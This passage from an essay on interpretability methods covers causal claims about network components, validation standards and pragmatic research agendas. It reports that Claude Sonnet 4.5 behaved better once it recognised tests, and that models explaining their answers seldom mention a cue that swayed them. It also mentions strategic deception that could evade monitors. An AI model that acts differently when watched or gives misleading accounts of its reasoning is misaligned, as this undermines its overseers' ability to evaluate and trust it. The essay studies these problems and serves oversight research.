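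If that program does as well as the head it replaces, the head's training history makes no difference to the model's answer once the weights are in place, just as the meaning of the soprano's words makes no difference to the effect of her singing. A selected function can still explain why the model contains a copying head. Dretske similarly argued that what an internal state indicates about the world explains why learning gave that state control over a movement.

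Selected functions also provide a standard for what counts as a mistake. If training favoured a head for copying the name that completes the sentence, the head malfunctions when it copies the other name. On Cummins's definition, it is less clear why this counts as a failure by the head rather than a contribution to a different result. Anyone who accepts Harding's condition that representations must be able to misrepresent needs a standard of this kind.

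### From a location to a mechanism

A functional label can be correct and causally relevant but still leave most of the behaviour unexplained. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticises many studies for treating a component with a causal effect as a mechanism. It defines a mechanistic explanation as an account of the relevant parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. A study that finds an important neuron but doesn't identify the operation it performs leaves out most of this. The paper draws a comparison with speech research, in which neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech-processing circuits were, but came to understand the parts of those circuits better only after proposing computational steps for them to carry out.

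Vilas and colleagues cite the work on editing facts as an example of what can go wrong. They suggest a step-by-step account of factual recall might have given the MLP layers a more accurate role and made the edits work as predicted. The edits that Hase and colleagues studied usually did work, and only the prediction of where they would work best failed. But Guo and colleagues got better results on some tests by editing the lookup stage, which supports the suggestion. Vilas and colleagues don't think the whole field makes this mistake, and they praise Wang and colleagues for breaking a circuit down into parts with activities.

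*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real entities, trace a causal process step by step, and could turn out to be false. It contrasts these step-by-step explanations with "telic" ones, which cite a thing's purpose or function. For example, "The head is there to copy names" would be telic, while "The head attends to 'Mary' and adds a vector that raises that name's score" would be a step in a causal explanation.

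Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the model's outputs. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it also gives the right intermediate activations at every layer, for inputs from a specified set. This is a better standard than matching outputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the causal steps are right. For example, in a network with h₁ = x, h₂ = x and output y = h₁, the explanation "y = h₂" gives the correct value for every unit on every input, but changing h₂ has no effect on y. They say elsewhere that an explanation's causal structure must be faithful to the model, and establishing that requires interventions as well as matching activations.

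According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, researchers can find one ideal explanation of this kind for a trained network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and a single step at a higher level has its own mechanism at a lower one. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend judging a division by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, because they also think that the best explanation depends on its intended use and the precision required.

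Williams and colleagues also warn that "feature" can mean either a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, or the content that the vehicle represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Only the vehicle takes part in the network's computation, but the content helps us understand how vehicles interact. If amplifying the direction produced some text, then the claim that "the bridge feature" caused the text is true of the direction. It is still an open question whether the direction had this effect because it represents the bridge, just as the soprano example leaves open a question about meaning.

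Their case for more than one division draws partly on how larger sparse autoencoders split features. When one feature for base64 text becomes three in a larger autoencoder, both autoencoders can be right. But for a particular effect, proportionality gives a reason to prefer one description. If swapping the three narrower features for one another leaves the output unchanged, "it was base64" explains the output better. If the output changes, the explanation has to include which kind of base64 it was.

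## What should a causal claim about a component state and test?

To choose between "it was base64" and a narrower description, researchers have to say which changes to the model they compared, and on which inputs. Published claims about components often leave this out. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to fix this, partly by borrowing standards from fields that have debated causal claims for longer, such as statistics and econometrics.

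### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about whether two things go together in the observed data, intervention questions are about what happens when someone changes one of them, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level generally doesn't answer questions at the next.

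Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to a language model's refusals:

| Level | Question | What the answer can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect carries over to new kinds of prompt |
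| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this prompt? | On this run, it would have | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, and still refuses 50 after an intervention. The average effect is zero, but the intervention may have changed none of the answers or reversed all of them. Researchers can tell these cases apart by running every prompt with and without the intervention. They can't do this in a drug trial, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

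Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about models largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic when the question specifies which activations to change. Their judgement is fairer for questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful. Testing this requires first deciding which activations count as recognising harm and which others to hold fixed.

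### What the claim is about

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it. For example, it could be how well a probe can decode a concept, or how much the output changes when someone alters the decoded concept. The intervention class is the set of changes the claim covers.

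The equivalence class contains all the hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare it to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class. The twelve successful mappings of the XOR network all assign one neuron the same role but differ on the algorithm, so the role is identifiable and the algorithm is not.

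In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as being at a higher level than the evidence. This figure depends on how one reads a few common verbs. For instance, they treat "encodes" as possibly counterfactual, but a researcher who writes that a layer encodes sentiment may mean only that a probe can decode it. Joshi and colleagues therefore attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

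### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask for something further. A validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, reports what happened in an experiment. It supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three:

- The components tested include every pathway that produces the behaviour.
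- Patching doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant.
- The measured quantity captures the behaviour that the claim names.

Each of these can fail, as backup heads, the subspace illusion and the two meanings of "in-context learning" show.

Lin and Liu follow the example of econometrics, where researchers are expected to state such assumptions openly. Researchers studying a job-training scheme, for example, may have to assume that training one person doesn't affect another's chances of finding work. Stating that assumption lets readers argue about it directly.

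Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identifying assumptions, though six partly discussed their assumptions. Five presented a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three partly did so. The other two were about how validation can go wrong.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. Some of their descriptions also don't match the papers well. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the circuit for the names task has 26. They complain that Wang and colleagues never engaged with parallel pathways, but Wang and colleagues found the backup heads. They also record no test that could have falsified the circuit, although Wang and colleagues searched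 for sets of heads that would expose gaps in it, which tested the first assumption on Lin and Liu's list. Finally, they write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the subspace they patched was the sole source of the effect, when that paper's main point was that such an inference can fail.

Despite these errors, the finding that no paper has a dedicated section still holds. But it is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because authors can test an assumption without giving it a section.

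A larger audit of 30 papers adds little on this point. It again recorded no dedicated sections, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text. They also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a validation score for them. Between 19 and 26 papers made that substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

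Lin and Liu point out that their recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it, and to number the assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, authors should test it or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu accept that authors could turn this into boilerplate. Even then, it would be easier to notice that a paper about "the circuit" assumes there is only one.

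### An effect specific to the variable

Patching or steering almost anything in a network changes the output a little, so a change in the output is weak evidence about what the altered component represents. In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposed subtracting this generic effect:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

Specificity is the difference Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀), where Δ(I_C) is the effect of an intervention that supposedly works through a variable C, and Δ(I₀) is the effect of a control built the same way but without information about C. The evidence supports a claim about C only if this difference is reliably in the predicted direction. Quirke's clock-arithmetic head would fail this test, with a specificity of −0.129, because the control patch had the larger effect.

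Eftekharizadeh used this standard to study whether a model draws on the cause of its answer when it explains that answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Asked why they had chosen it, the models seldom mentioned the expert. They did so at most 1.8% of the time in three of the four models tested, and 6.4% of the time in the fourth. A model might still use the expert's opinion while writing an explanation that leaves it out, so Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence inside the models. Each kind of evidence has an innocent explanation and needs its own control:

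| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Those components matter for any text | Other components of the same kind, layer and general importance |
| Activations from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from runs with a different cue or a neutral text |
| A direction predicts which option the expert named | The model doesn't use that direction | A direction fitted to scrambled labels |

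In the three main models Eftekharizadeh tested, every favourable result failed its control. The result that came closest to passing involved a direction that predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95. In all three repetitions, changing activations along this direction had a larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry. The claim would have passed if that had been the only control, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect.

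The scrambled control may sometimes be too strict, since a direction fitted to wrong labels could happen to overlap with the right one. A failed control therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the cue. The model could also use the cue somewhere else, so Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established" for the pathway tested.

The fourth model passed on one measure. However, Eftekharizadeh found that the test and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts, even though the directions had the same length. The comparison also changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so it did not separate the two. Eftekharizadeh had fixed the criterion before looking at the test data, and reported the pass with both problems instead of tightening the criterion afterwards.

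### Checking every step

A claim that a network follows a whole algorithm needs evidence about more than one variable. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, write the proposed algorithm as a program with as many steps as the network has parts. One set of functions translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The explanation has to meet four conditions, each on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

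1. After every step, the network's translated activations match the program's state.
2. Each step of the program, given the network's translated activations from the step before, produces the right next state.
3. Replacing everything up to a given step with the program leaves the network's output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step with the program's version leaves the output unchanged.

Conditions 1 and 3 are both needed because small errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every input meets an error at some step. Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with five variables can be true. They concluded that it first parses the formula into clauses and then tries different assignments of true and false to the variables.

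They regard the conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. One reason for caution is that researchers choose the translations, and a flexible enough translation might do some of the computing itself, as the nonlinear mappings did in Pythia models with random weights.

### How many tests are enough?

Any of these scores comes from a limited number of runs, and researchers often watch the results as they come in. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July, treats each score as an estimate of

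θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input from a stated distribution, I is an intervention from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. Both distributions are part of the claim. If a test swaps each of an explanation's variables with probability 0.1, a high score means that the explanation survives mild interference. With probability 0.5, the same score would mean much more.

A standard inequality gives the number of tests needed to estimate θ to within ε with confidence 1 − δ:

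n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the score to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 tests, and estimating it to within 2 points takes 4,612. These figures hold only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops when the score looks good will tend to report too high a score.

Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at once, so researchers can stop testing whenever they like. With the simplest version, the margin after 738 tests is about 10.9 points instead of 5. A more elaborate version takes advantage of scores that vary little, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to break an explanation, provided they give those tests less weight in the average. Looking for failures is good practice, but without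 this weighting it would change what the average measures.

The guarantee covers the number and not its interpretation. For patching, Asiaee scores how much of the clean behaviour a patch restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Values below 0 then count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. Suppose a patch has a recovery of 0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the rest. Its average recovery is zero, but its adjusted score is 0.05. With enough tests, a researcher could be very confident that the score is above zero, even though the patch has no effect on average. A control like Eftekharizadeh's would help, since a useless control patch should get a similar score.

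### Does a useful tool need a mechanism?

Much of this effort may be unnecessary for someone who only wants a tool that works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a real goal. Nanda and colleagues think interpretability's practical successes so far came from very incomplete understanding.

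Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to show that the direction was unique or explain how the model recognises a test.

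However, they did need a claim about the variable. The 8% is informative about the model's behaviour outside tests only if the subtraction worked by making the model less aware of being tested, rather than by simply disrupting its good behaviour. Comparing this result with the effect of other directions is therefore part of making the tool useful, even for a pragmatist.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds beyond that task. Nanda and colleagues share this worry, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Both groups cite similar evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoder features did not generalise well to new kinds of data. Nanda and colleagues took this as a reason to work less on sparse autoencoders.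 Joshi and colleagues think it shows that the training data never determined which features would generalise, and they think researchers should work out what data would determine this.

How much a tool needs depends on its job. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier can tolerate features that are thoroughly mixed together. If an invertible matrix A mixes the activations h, a linear monitor with weights w can compensate exactly:

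w·h = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah)

To steer a model, researchers must separate the dimensions that concern a concept from the rest, and to edit one piece of knowledge, they must separate individual elements. The pragmatic reply is therefore most convincing for monitors. But even a monitor may need to cover rival mechanisms. If a model can produce a behaviour by two routes, a monitor that detects only one will miss some cases, even if it did well in testing.

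Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components, and now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less, and monitors that inspect activations become more urgent.

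Another reason is that people want to know why models have misbehaved in real incidents. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" or which parts of its context drove a decision. These are counterfactual and explanatory questions about a single run. Investigators have to answer them, even though a monitor can succeed without those answers, so the turn towards practical work doesn't remove the need for causal claims.

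### Rewriting "head 9.9 is a name mover"

A version of this identification that meets most of the demands above might read:

> In GPT-2 small, head 9.9's direct contribution to the output raises the score of the particular name it attends to. In sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", we can replace that contribution with the one the head makes when "Mary" is changed to "Anna" or to "Lisa". On at least 90% of such sentences, the contribution from the "Anna" version raises the score of "Anna" more than the contribution from the "Lisa" version does.

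This is a claim about interventions, and the quantity to estimate is the share of sentences on which "Anna" gains more from the first replacement than from the control. The control also removes "Mary" and brings in a new name, so any difference should come from which new name is used. Because the replacement affects only the head's direct route to the output, later heads keep their original activations and can't compensate. To test the claim, researchers could list the sentence templates and names in advance and draw 738 sentences at random. If "Anna" gained more from the first replacement on at least 95% of them, the result would support the 90% figure at 95% confidence.

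Wang and colleagues' copying test makes a good result likely. But when they replaced the head's contribution, they measured the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John", so that experiment doesn't show whether the new name's score rises.

The rewritten claim doesn't imply that head 9.9 is the only name mover, and heads 9.6 and 10.0 might well pass the same test. It also doesn't explain why the head attends to "Mary". If "Lisa" helped "Anna" just as much, the head would still affect the answer, but researchers would have to stop calling it a name mover.
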